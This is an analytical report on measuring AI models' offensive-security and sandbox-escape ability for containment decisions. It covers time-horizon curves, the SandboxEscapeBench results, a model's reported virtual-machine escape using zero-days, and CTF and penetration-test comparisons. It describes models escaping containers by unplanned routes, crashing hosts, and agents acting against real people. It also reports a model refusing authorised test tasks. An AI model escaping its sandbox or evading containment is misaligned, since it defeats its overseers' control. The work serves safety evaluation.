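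Irregular keeps the designs of these tasks private because models may have seen public ones in training. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that leading models' success rates on the hard tier stayed near zero until mid-2025, then rose to roughly 60% by late autumn. Each figure is an average over the best models of the time, and both the models and the software around them improved. Even so, a laboratory that had treated the near-zero score as a safety margin would have lost most of that margin in about half a year. Irregular noted at the time that models still struggled with long chains of actions in realistic networks, but by spring 2026 they could complete some of those too.

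### The time-horizon curve

METR combined human-time ratings with model results to produce a single number, the time horizon. This is the human-time rating of tasks at which a model succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. Evaluators run the model on tasks of many different lengths and fit a curve to the successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · log₂(H/t)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *H* is the model's 50% horizon and *b* is the slope. If *t* equals *H*, the logarithm is zero and the probability of success is one half. Each doubling of *t* divides the odds of success by e^*b*, so a larger *b* makes success fall faster as tasks get longer.

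The curve is adapted from item response theory, which exam designers developed to put students and questions on one scale. The probability of a correct answer depends on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. As Peters explains it, METR's contribution was to use the time a task takes people as a proxy for its difficulty. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two adds as much difficulty as going from ten to twenty.

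Take a model with a horizon of 3.2 hours and assume a slope of 0.6. On a 30-minute task, log₂(3.2/0.5) is about 2.68, so

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.61)) ≈ 0.83.

On a 16-hour task, log₂(3.2/16) is about −2.32, so

P = 1 / (1 + e^(1.39)) ≈ 0.20.

The model succeeds on about five in six of the tasks that would take a person half an hour, and on one in five of those that would take two working days.

A 50% horizon is therefore not a safe limit. Suppose a model has a 3.2-hour horizon and a barrier would take an expert 16 hours to get through, five times as long. If an escape were like the tasks in the test, the model would have a 20% chance of getting through at the first attempt. On the same curve, the chance falls to 1% only for tasks that take a person about 650 hours, or sixteen working weeks. With a slope of 1.5, it would fall to 1% at about 27 hours, so the slope matters as much as the horizon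 here. Neither 1% estimate should be taken literally, because both depend on the part of the curve with the least data.

A 20% success rate on 16-hour tasks is an average over those tasks. The model might solve one in five of them every time and never solve the others. Repeated attempts then wouldn't help, and the result would depend on which kind of task the barrier is. Or the model might solve each task on one attempt in five, in which case ten independent attempts would give an 89% chance of at least one success. To tell these cases apart, a laboratory needs the results of repeated runs on each task, which a published horizon doesn't include.

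### From six minutes to three hours

In the 2025 study, a hobby project that Peters paid for personally, the best models had a 50% horizon of about six minutes for hacking, at a time when METR's horizon for software engineering was about an hour. A 2026 follow-up by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research organisation, found a hacking horizon of just over three hours for the best models.

Peters, a software engineer, used five benchmarks, with tasks ranging from short terminal commands to the hardest Cybench challenges. Models got one attempt per task, and on the CTF tasks they could make at most 15 or 25 tool calls (uses of a command line or other software). Only Cybench had recorded human times. For most of the other benchmarks, Peters estimated the times with help from a language model. He used Cybench tasks as reference points for the other contest problems, so the unusually fast times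 of winning teams influenced those ratings too. When a commenter raised this, Peters agreed that it could be a significant reason for the low horizons.

Peters and a collaborator, Jack Payne, planned the extension to address these weaknesses by using professional time estimates, running each task several times, and including tasks based on vulnerabilities in real software as well as contest puzzles. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes the resulting research note from Lyptus. The study used seven benchmarks and 291 tasks, with time estimates calibrated by ten offensive-security professionals. The 50% horizon was 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Horizons doubled every 9.8 months across leading models released since 2019, and every 5.7 months across those released since 2024. The two newest models were above both trend lines. The best open-weight model, GLM-5,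 was 5.7 months behind.

The increase from six minutes to 3.2 hours is 32-fold, or five doublings. The best models in the earlier study came out between April and June 2025, and Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. At one doubling every 5.7 months, ten months of progress would account for a factor of about 3.4. That leaves a factor of nine or ten, most of which is probably due to differences in measurement: slower and more typical human times, more generous limits on the models, and a different mix of tasks. Some may be real progress above the trend. The two studies differ in too many ways to separate these effects.

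The doubling times barely differ, at about five months in the first study and 5.7 in the second, because the formula uses only the ratio *H*/*t*. If every human time in the dataset were ten times longer, every model's horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. Evaluators can therefore measure the trend fairly well even if they disagree about who counts as an expert. But to decide how strong a sandbox should be, they need the horizon itself, which that disagreement affects.

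The amount of computation a model gets makes the level even less certain. The three-hour horizons were for a budget of two million tokens per attempt. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. But Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* (2026), a summary of the study. Those tasks got a second attempt as well as a larger budget, so part of the increase may be due to luck. The summary also lists no human time above 6.8 hours in any of the benchmarks, so a 10.5-hour horizon would exceed the longest task.

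AISI found in tests on simulated networks that performance improved steadily with the logarithm of the number of tokens used, with no sign of levelling off. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. A model's time horizon therefore applies only to a particular token budget, and a model working inside its developer's systems may well have a larger budget than an evaluator could afford.

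### Models at the top of the scale

AISI reports its own time horizons for hacking, mainly at an 80% success rate. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. The stricter threshold accounts for much of the gap between this and the much higher Lyptus figures. With the assumed slope of 0.6, a 16-minute horizon at 80% is equivalent to about 80 minutes at 50%. Sonnet 4.5 was also older than the top two models in the Lyptus study.

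| Estimate | Source of human times | Success rate | Budget per task | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, 2025 | Mostly AI-assisted estimates, with first-solve times for Cybench | 50% | 15 or 25 tool calls on CTF tasks | 6 minutes (best models) | About 5 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | 50% | 2 million tokens | 3.2 hours (Opus 4.6) | 5.7 months since 2024 |
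| AISI, 2026 | Timed experts for over a third of tasks, estimates for the rest | 80% | 2.5 million tokens | 16 minutes (Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and revised it to 4.7 months in February 2026. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above the trend. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

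AISI also could not say exactly how far above the trend Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were. Its longest task is rated at 12 hours, and only six are rated at eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth as well when AISI removed the cap. Calculating a time horizon requires tasks long enough for the model to start failing, and without the cap there were too few failures. AISI keeps the cap so that it can still compare models, and accepts that this understates what they can do.

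The six longest tasks have the fewest human timings. This problem is likely to get worse, because human baselines take more labour as tasks get longer. An evaluator can time a dozen professionals on a one-hour problem in an afternoon, but timing a dozen on a one-month problem would take a year of expert labour for a single data point, and some of the experts would probably fail.

Evaluators have mostly moved on to harder tests instead. AISI's simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult simulated network AISI had built. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6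 Astra* describes another new test, FrontierCyber, which uses real systems grouped by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These results show that models are still improving quickly, and the FrontierCyber score leaves plenty of room for progress. But neither that score, 86 out of 226, nor a Cybench percentage can be converted into expert hours. The tasks with good human timings are too easy for the strongest models of late 2026, so a time horizon estimated from those tasks is at best a lower bound for these models.

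### Inferring human times from model results

If timing people is too expensive, it may be possible to estimate how long a task would take them from how models perform on it. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tried this in *BRIDGE*, using item response theory. They estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty using only the successes and failures of many models on several benchmarks. A task counts as hard if only the more capable models solve it.

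The resulting difficulties have no natural unit. To convert them into time, Liu and colleagues used METR's 170 tasks, which already had human times, and fitted a straight line:

log(human time) = slope × difficulty + intercept

The line fit well, with difficulty accounting for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied human time by about 2.26. Anyone with enough model results on a new task can use the line to predict how long the task would take a person.

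Cybench's first-solve times were not used to fit the line, so they could be used to test it. For 92.3% of the tasks, the prediction was between half and twice the recorded time, which is probably more accurate than most people's guesses would be. However, the R² was only 0.45, so the method was much worse at explaining which tasks took longer than others. Liu and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate expert times from the task descriptions. Both models' estimates were consistently longer than the first-solve times, as one would expect if the estimates were for an ordinary expert and the records were set by champion teams.

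BRIDGE's close match to first-solve times is more puzzling. Its predictions are based on METR's human times, which come from people with relevant expertise rather than contest winners, so they should also be well above first-solve times. Task selection may partly explain why they aren't. Liu and colleagues left out every Cybench task that no model had solved, because they couldn't reliably estimate its difficulty. Those tasks were the most likely to have long predicted times, so leaving them out would bring the predictions closer to first-solve times.

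Using BRIDGE can also make the comparison with humans circular. Suppose an evaluator uses it to rate new attack tasks that no person has done, then reports that a model can do attacks that take people two hours. The two-hour rating means that the tasks are about as hard *for models* as METR's two-hour tasks were, so the comparison with humans depends entirely on the assumption that the old relationship between human and model difficulty still holds. If some kind of attack is easy for models and slow for people, BRIDGE will give it a short human time, and the results won't show the model's advantage over human attackers.

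Liu and colleagues' doubling time of about six months gives some support to METR's trend, since they also drew on other benchmarks. They present this support as independent, but they used METR's human times to set the scale, included METR's model results in their data, and based their theoretical argument for the straight line on METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially.

A laboratory could still use BRIDGE to predict times for tasks that fall between those people have done, and check a sample of the predictions by timing people. BRIDGE is much less useful for judging a barrier that no model has yet broken, because it needs at least one success to estimate a task's difficulty.

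## Measuring escape from a sandbox

A model's results on general hacking tasks are only indirect evidence about containment, because few of those tasks involve escaping a contained environment. SandboxEscapeBench tests escape directly. Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and AISI released it in March 2026 and updated their paper after a newer model had solved every task. They rated the tasks by how difficult they are for humans, so the benchmark is the closest available thing to a human-anchored test of escape skill.

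Few other benchmarks measure sandbox escape. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) counts six papers on escape and adversarial benchmarks, and some of those measure something other than escape. RedCode, for example, tests whether an agent will run or write code that evaluators already know to be risky.

### How the test works

In most of the 18 tasks, the model has full administrator rights inside its container. It also has an internet connection, but no search tool. It can run commands and submit a flag. Its instructions permit it to try to escape, but don't reveal the weakness. Nobody monitors the container, so the model doesn't need to be stealthy. Only its token budget limits how long it can keep trying.

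The planted weaknesses are in three layers of container software. Four tasks concern orchestration, the software that manages containers across many machines; eight concern the runtime, which starts containers and controls what they may do; and six concern the kernel. Some weaknesses are careless settings that give a container too much access, and others are software flaws that have had patches for years. Marchand and colleagues chose weaknesses that are well documented and occur in practice, and wrote a reference solution for each task to prove it was solvable. They left out hardware flaws, escapes from the hypervisor and attempts to persuade the people running the test.

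Because every weakness was already public, the designers could set the difficulty of each task and give every model the same problem. A search for zero-days would have no fixed difficulty. But models were probably trained on descriptions of many of the public weaknesses, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. AISI keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations.

The benchmark also doesn't measure harm that a model does without escaping, using access it already has. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents used the internet access it had given them to act against real people.

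### Three experts and no stopwatch

The human times are one expert's estimates rather than measured times. The expert assumed a professional who knows that escape is the goal, can look things up online and takes a fairly direct route to the solution. A real professional would probably spend some time on dead ends, so the estimates may be too low.

The five difficulty levels don't match the time estimates very well either. All three level-5 tasks have estimates of one to two hours, but so do three of the seven level-3 tasks. The two level-4 tasks have shorter estimates, of 30 to 60 minutes and about an hour. This seems to be because the definitions of the levels mostly describe the kind of work involved. Level 3, for instance, requires knowledge of a specific weakness or a process with several steps, while level 5 requires a deep understanding of the system. The levels are therefore closer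 to AISI's skill labels than to human-time ratings.

Two more experts rated the tasks without seeing the first expert's ratings. Marchand and colleagues measured the agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between experts rating the same task, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between ratings picked at random from the whole set. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. If we treat the levels as evenly spaced and measure disagreement by the squared difference between two ratings, the published ratings give *D*ₒ ≈ 0.67 and *D*ₑ ≈ 3.47, so alpha is about 0.81. Marchand and colleagues used a version that relies only on the order of the levels, and got 0.816. Researchers often treat 0.8 as the threshold for reliable ratings.

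Much of this agreement comes from the easy tasks, which the experts easily told apart from the hard ones. On the twelve tasks that the first expert rated 3 or higher, the three pairs of experts gave identical ratings to only six, five and three tasks. Alpha for those twelve is about 0.42 when the levels are treated as evenly spaced. Three of the twelve received a 3 from one expert and a 5 from another. The ratings are good enough to separate easy escapes from hard ones, but I doubt that they can separate level 3 from level 5.

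### Results from late 2025

Marchand and colleagues first tested nine models, with five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They later gave newer models 100 million tokens per attempt. The table shows the share of successful attempts for two models from each round.

| Level | Tasks | Estimated human time | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.5 (100M tokens) | Claude Mythos Preview (100M tokens) |
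|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | About 10 to 30 minutes | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | About 30 minutes to 2 hours | 41% | 41% | 66% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to about 1 hour | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | 0% | 14% | 47% | 87% |
| All | 18 | | 49% | 52% | 64% | 84% |

The best models of late 2025 always escaped at levels 1 and 2, which cover mistakes that developers commonly make when they set up containers in a hurry. Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of its attempts overall, and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in 16%.

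The 41% at level 3 averages two extremes. GPT-5 succeeded in at least four of five attempts on three of the seven tasks, and never on the other four. Opus 4.5 had the same pattern on the same tasks. Two of the three tasks they could do have human-time estimates of one to two hours, while one they always failed has an estimate of about 30 minutes. For these models, success depended on which weakness they faced, and the human-time estimate predicted success poorly.

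Five attempts are also too few to rule out a substantial success rate. If a model fails all five, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate still extends to 43%. A laboratory can't treat a zero in these results as evidence that a barrier would hold against many attempts.

Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so RAND's lowest grade of attacker, an amateur with $1,000, could pay for roughly a thousand of them. Averaged over many tasks, the success rate rose approximately with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each tenfold increase in tokens added a similar number of percentage points. On some tasks, the successful runs all used a similar number of tokens, as if the model had to do a minimum amount of work. On others, the number varied widely, and several short attempts might be a better use of the same budget than one long one.

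In a separate experiment, Marchand and colleagues told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 what the weakness was. Both escaped much sooner on small token budgets, which suggests that finding the weakness took up much of their early effort. With more tokens, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. Common Criteria scores an attacker's knowledge of the product separately from expertise, and the result for Opus 4.5 is a good reason to score models the same way.

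### Refusals and unplanned routes

GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but succeeded in only 27% of attempts. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skill at this kind of work. Another possible explanation, based on their transcripts, is that it often refused or gave up early. GPT-5.2 refused four of the 18 tasks in its first response and used refusal language in 46% of its runs, typically while asking for authorisation. It regularly gave up after 20 or 30 commands and declared the task impossible or beyond its abilities. Opus 4.5, by contrast, kept working in its failed runs until it reached the token limit.

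GPT-5.2's score probably reflects a tendency to give up as well as a lack of ability. A laboratory that set isolation by score alone would put GPT-5.2 in a weaker sandbox than GPT-5, even though a different prompt or a little more training might make GPT-5.2 keep trying.

During development, models also found four ways out that the designers had not planned. Two used default login credentials the designers had left active in the virtual machine. In the other two, the designers had chosen an old kernel for one known flaw, and the model used a different flaw in it. Marchand and colleagues closed all four routes. The designers were security specialists building sandboxes to test escape, so ordinary developers have probably left similar openings.

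An unplanned route also makes the human rating irrelevant, because the expert estimated the time for a different attack. This may explain an inconsistency in the results. In their main discussion, Marchand and colleagues report no successes at levels 4 and 5 in the first round, but their full results show that Opus 4.5 succeeded in two of five attempts at a level-5 task, one of those on which it found an unplanned route.

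### Mythos Preview and the crashes

Mythos Preview succeeded in 76 of its 90 attempts. In the other 14, it crashed its own sandbox while trying to exploit it and could not continue. Crashes also accounted for 65% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures, 63% of GPT-5.4 Pro's and 47% of GPT-5.5's. The crashes tended to happen early in a run, so a larger token budget would not have helped much.

Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in a real deployment it would attract attention and stop the model from acting. That is reasonable if someone investigates the crash. But if the system automatically starts a fresh sandbox and resumes the task, a crash only delays the model.

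The crashes also make the human ratings harder to interpret. Mythos Preview succeeded in 87% of attempts at level 5 but only 30% at level 4, where the estimated human times are shorter. GPT-5.5 and the other new models in the update never succeeded at level 4, though all had some success at level 5. Level 4 has only two tasks, so these percentages are imprecise. All seven of Mythos Preview's failures at level 4 were crashes, so its low score may be mainly due to those two sandboxes breaking easily.

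To show how fast models had improved, Marchand and colleagues write that Opus 4.5 succeeded on 56% of samples, while Mythos Preview succeeded at least once on 100%. As worded, the first figure is a success rate per attempt and the second is the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts. The two can't be compared directly, since a model that succeeds in one attempt out of five gets full credit under the second measure. The task-by-task results allow a fairer comparison:

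| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 52% | 84% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 10 of 18 (56%) | 18 of 18 (100%) |

The 56% may therefore be a mislabeled at-least-once rate. The improvement is large on either measure, but Mythos Preview also had 40 times as many tokens per attempt, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

Saturation here means that Mythos Preview can exploit known container weaknesses that would take an experienced professional up to an hour or two. This doesn't help much in placing the model among RAND's attacker grades, because even amateurs have a fair chance of exploiting a flaw that already has a patch. A test of finding and exploiting zero-days would distinguish the grades much better.

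The results provide even less evidence about a container without any of the planted weaknesses. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* quotes the paper's statement that correctly configured, up-to-date containers remained appropriate isolation for the models of the time. In the updated version, Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat isolation by plain Docker, the most common kind of container, as insufficient by default. The benchmark doesn't include a fully patched container, so neither statement rests on an attempt to escape from one.

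### Tests without a planted weakness

Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench* has 15 challenges: eight on escaping from a container, three on sending data past network filters and four on finding hidden credentials. One of the escape challenges uses a default container with no deliberate weakness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to get out. The other seven do not distinguish well between models. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved the same five, with hints, and one of the two they failed lacked files that the intended solution needed. The challenges have no human ratings. Developers can still use the software to test their own containers, but a model's failure to escape may mean only that it didn't try the right thing.

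Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), a sponsored article by a researcher at the security vendor Escape, covers newer models. Escape put four Claude models in eleven containers, nine misconfigured and two hardened, with a budget of $2 per attempt. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 escaped from eight of the misconfigured containers, and Opus 5.5 also escaped from the ninth. No model escaped from the hardened containers, one of which used gVisor, software that handles many of a program's kernel requests itself so that fewer reach the host's kernel. But when the stronger models couldn't find a way out, they tried only 7 to 22 things before stopping, so the hardened containers faced a fairly brief attack.

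Edera sells a product that runs each workload in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and it tested this product against the 18 SandboxEscapeBench scenarios. It reports that the product blocked 16 and mitigated one. The last remained open because it depends on an operator giving the workload access to the host's files. Edera ran 14 of the scenarios on a live system and assessed the other four without running them. Many of the planted weaknesses don't exist in its product, so the result mostly confirms that the product has a different design.

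Edera's second test is more relevant. Edera gave Claude Opus 4.6 administrator rights inside one of its virtual machines, supplied documentation, answered the model's questions and let it look for new flaws for days. Opus 4.6 did not escape. This is some evidence that the virtual machine is secure, but Edera had a commercial interest in the result, and Opus 4.6 had done considerably worse than Mythos Preview on SandboxEscapeBench.

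A stronger model did get out of an ordinary virtual machine. In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), a researcher at the security firm set GPT-5.6-Cyber to work on a virtual machine of the kind the researcher normally used as a sandbox. Trail of Bits counts three escapes:

- In the first, the model built an exploit for a recently disclosed flaw and crashed the host after about an hour. It had not retrieved the flag, so this was an attack on the host but not really an escape.
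- After the researcher installed the available updates, the model escaped by combining two flaws that the software's developers had already fixed. The fixes had not reached the researcher's version of Linux.
- The researcher then rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code. The model escaped again, using three zero-days and one flaw for which the researcher's version of Linux still lacked the fix.

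The model worked for about twelve hours at a stretch with little help. The researcher mainly restarted the computer when the model crashed it, so a crash did not end the attempt as it would have in SandboxEscapeBench. The test involved one researcher and one machine, with no repeated trials. The researcher had also turned off some of the host's hardware protections, although the final escape did not rely on that. The agent ran on the host and logged in to the virtual machine, so it would start from a different position in a laboratory's sandbox. Still, a single escape shows that this setup was not safe, and OpenAI later reported that its own models escaped hardened virtual machines, which makes a fluke unlikely.

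GPT-5.6-Cyber crashed the host but did not escape from Firecracker, virtual machine software with a deliberately small attack surface. Trail of Bits thinks the model might have escaped with more time. Yibelo has since reported an escape with full control of the host in *Firecracker VM Escape*. That work was exploit research by a security vendor, not a test of a model.

No person attacked the same virtual machine for comparison, and Trail of Bits doesn't estimate how long a person would have needed. In the earlier Common Criteria example, the assumed time for an expert to find and exploit a flaw in a hypervisor was nearly three months. If a person would have needed anywhere near that long here, GPT-5.6-Cyber's escape was far beyond SandboxEscapeBench's scale, which ends at one or two hours.

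## Comparing models with competitors and professional testers

Hacking contests and side-by-side penetration tests (authorised attacks on an organisation's real systems) give people and models the same targets. Almost none of them involve leaving a sandbox, so the results measure general attack skill. But they record what people did, whereas SandboxEscapeBench relies on an expert's estimates.

### Hack The Box and Palisade, spring 2025

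In March 2025 Palisade Research and Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, held a 48-hour contest for human teams and autonomous agents. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands, keep notes and work without help. The 20 challenges covered cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

Accounts differ on how many AI teams competed and how well they did. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports eight AI teams, five of which solved 19 of the 20 challenges. Palisade's paper, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, reports six AI teams running seven agents, four of which solved 19. Palisade lists every agent with its rank, so its count is probably right. The best agent, CAI, came 20th of 403 registered teams. According to Hack The Box, 19 human teams solved all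 20 challenges, so 20th was the highest possible rank for a team that missed one.

CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on its scaffold. Palisade entered Claude Code, an off-the-shelf coding agent, with a prompt about solving CTF challenges, and it placed 21st. The extra engineering made little visible difference here, although *CAI* (2025), the developers' own paper, reports that CAI was active for only three hours.

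To suit agents, Palisade had picked challenges they could solve on their own machines, and it aimed for a difficulty at which one of its simpler agents would solve about half. Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger Hack The Box contest later that month, was not tailored to agents. About two thirds of its 62 challenges required interaction with other machines, which Palisade's scaffolds could not handle well. CAI solved 20 and came 859th in a field with 8,129 human teams, while Palisade's Claude Code entry solved five and came 2,496th. The two agents had finished next to each other in the earlier contest, and the gap between them in this one was mostly due to their scaffolds.

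### Harder contests

Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests in 2025. Two were about defending a network, so they tell us little about attack skill. In the other five, Claude's results depended heavily on the difficulty of the contest:

| Contest | Claude's result |
|---|---|
| picoCTF, aimed at high-school students | 297th of 10,460 teams, with 32 of 41 challenges solved |
| Hack The Box and Palisade | 30th, with 19 of 20 solved |
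| PlaidCTF | None solved |
| DEF CON qualifier | None solved |
| Airbnb, for invited technology companies | 39th of about 180 teams, with 15 of 30 solved |

At the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days. Anthropic often ran several copies of Claude in parallel, which helped it get through the easy challenges quickly, but more time didn't help much with the hard ones. For containment, the final score is more informative than the early ranking, because a model needs one difficult exploit to escape a well-configured sandbox, however quickly it finds easy ones.

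PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier are among the hardest capture-the-flag contests. A model's score of zero in them is weaker evidence of low skill than it seems, since about 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing.

A newer model, GPT-5, did well at this level later in 2025. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes entering it in three contests, with people passing it the challenges. It came 25th in the qualifier for ASIS CTF, one of the year's top events, between the teams then ranked third and seventh in the world. GPT-5 Pro took 35 minutes to solve a cryptography challenge that only 32 of 368 teams solved. The human teams that solved it took a median of almost six hours, and the fastest took 25 minutes.

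GPT-5 solved only ten challenges across the three contests, yet it beat at least 90% of the active teams in each. In contests like these, three or four solves are enough for a very high percentile. Reworr and colleagues write that AI now outperforms 93% of human experts, but the 93% is a percentage of teams, and the comparison includes every team that solved at least one challenge.

CAI did better still in October 2025, in a 48-hour contest on the security of industrial control systems. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) reports that it led more than 1,000 teams between the seventh and eighth hours. Its developers stopped it after 24 hours, and it finished sixth with 32 of 34 challenges solved. The two it missed included the 1,000-point challenge, which only the top three teams solved. People fetched the challenges, submitted the flags and gave CAI some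 guidance, so it was not fully autonomous. It also used every official hint.

### NeuroGrid and the mixed field of 2026

The largest comparison so far is NeuroGrid, a 72-hour Hack The Box contest with 36 challenges, held in November 2025. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* gives results for the 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge. People oversaw the AI teams' agents, so "AI-assisted" is a more accurate label for those teams.

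Overall, the AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams. Among the top 5% of teams the ratio was 1.69. Part of the overall gap comes from people who barely took part. About 73% of AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of human-only teams. If these figures cover the same teams as the 3.2 ratio, then among teams that solved anything the ratio was about

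3.2 ÷ (73/46) ≈ 2.0.

The 1.69 is a fairer comparison of serious competitors, but the top 5% of 120 teams is only six teams.

The advantage was largest on medium-difficulty challenges, and there were three challenges that no AI-assisted team completed. One human team solved all 36, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32. The best AI-assisted teams were three to four times as fast as the best human-only teams. Human oversight may also have held some agents back. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a study of a live contest, found that poor prompting by the players was often the main bottleneck.

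NeuroGrid is also the source of Help Net Security's headline *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, although most of the article is about Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark. The 2026 event can't show whether people were still ahead, because the best teams mixed people and agents. Seventeen of the top 25 had an agent account. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, up from three the year before, but the challenges had also changed.

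The human field in a contest can change quickly, as it did in picoCTF. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analyses six years of data from the contest. The median time until some team first solved a hard challenge fell from around 40 minutes in 2025 to five minutes in 2026, and the top fifty teams all finished 2026 with perfect scores. Kearns and colleagues can't observe who used AI, but consider AI use the most plausible main cause.

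### How to read a contest percentile

A percentile depends on who else enters. Take an invented contest with 30 challenges and 1,000 human teams. Fifty teams solve more than 12 challenges, 450 solve between 1 and 11, and 500 solve none. A model that solves 12 has beaten 950 of the 1,000 teams:

950 / 1,000 = 95%.

Leaving out the teams that solved nothing gives

450 / 500 = 90%.

Now suppose that the organisers use the same 30 challenges as a qualifier for the best 80 of these teams, and that everyone gets the same score as before. The model still beats only the 30 teams below it:

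30 / 80 = 37.5%.

The same 12 solves put the model at the 95th percentile of the open field but well below the median of the qualifier.

The first of these effects is easy to see in the real results:

| Contest | AI entrant | Rank | Position among registered teams | Position among teams with at least one solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box and Palisade | CAI | 20th | Top 5% | Top 13% |
| Cyber Apocalypse | CAI | 859th | Top 11% | Top 22% |
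| picoCTF 2025 | Claude | 297th | Top 3% | Top 5% |
| ASIS CTF qualifier | GPT-5 | 25th | Top 4% | Top 7% |

Counting only active teams is usually fairer, since registering takes no skill, but it still includes teams that solved only one easy challenge. Claude's better-sounding position at picoCTF doesn't show that it is more skilled than GPT-5, which competed at ASIS, because picoCTF is a contest for high-school students.

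Most entrants are also teams. Many of the top teams in the Palisade contest had five members, so beating one of those teams is a stronger result than beating a typical member of it. Team size is an imperfect predictor of performance, though, since a team of two came second. An AI entry can also be many copies of a model, and the number of copies depends mostly on budget.

Incentives affect the results of both people and AI agents. Some people play for an evening out of curiosity, while others practise together for years. Palisade invited nine AI security startups to the March contest and none accepted, so the agents that took part may not have been the best available. An agent's result also depends on the attention of the person running it. Anthropic started Claude 32 minutes late in that contest because the researcher responsible was moving into a new apartment, and it calculates that starting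 on time would have moved Claude from 30th to 22nd.

When human competitors use AI, a model's percentile is hard to compare across years. If half of the human entrants use a model, the percentile of the model being tested partly compares it with AI. The standard also rises over time. Kearns and colleagues found that 84% of picoCTF players who returned before AI tools were common improved their percentile, compared with 41% of those who returned after 2023. Claude's 32 solves would probably have earned a worse rank in 2026 than they did in 2025.

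The choice of challenges can matter as much as any of this, as CAI's two results in March 2025 show. For calibration, knowing which challenges the model solved, and what kinds of team solved the same ones, is more useful to a laboratory than knowing the model's rank.

### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

Contest challenges have planted solutions. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, instead used Stanford University's computer science network, which has about 8,000 machines. They recruited ten professionals, paid each a flat $2,000, and gave each a student-level account and up to ten hours of active work. According to Jones (2025), in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, many of the ten had previously found critical flaws in widely used applications. They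 are therefore a better-documented group than the entrants in most contests.

The agents had the same starting position. Lin and colleagues tested several existing scaffolds and built their own, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to sub-agents and a separate module checks their findings. One version of ARTEMIS used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

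Each finding scored points for technical complexity and for severity, and an entrant's total was the sum over all its findings:

*S* = Σ (*TC* + *W*)

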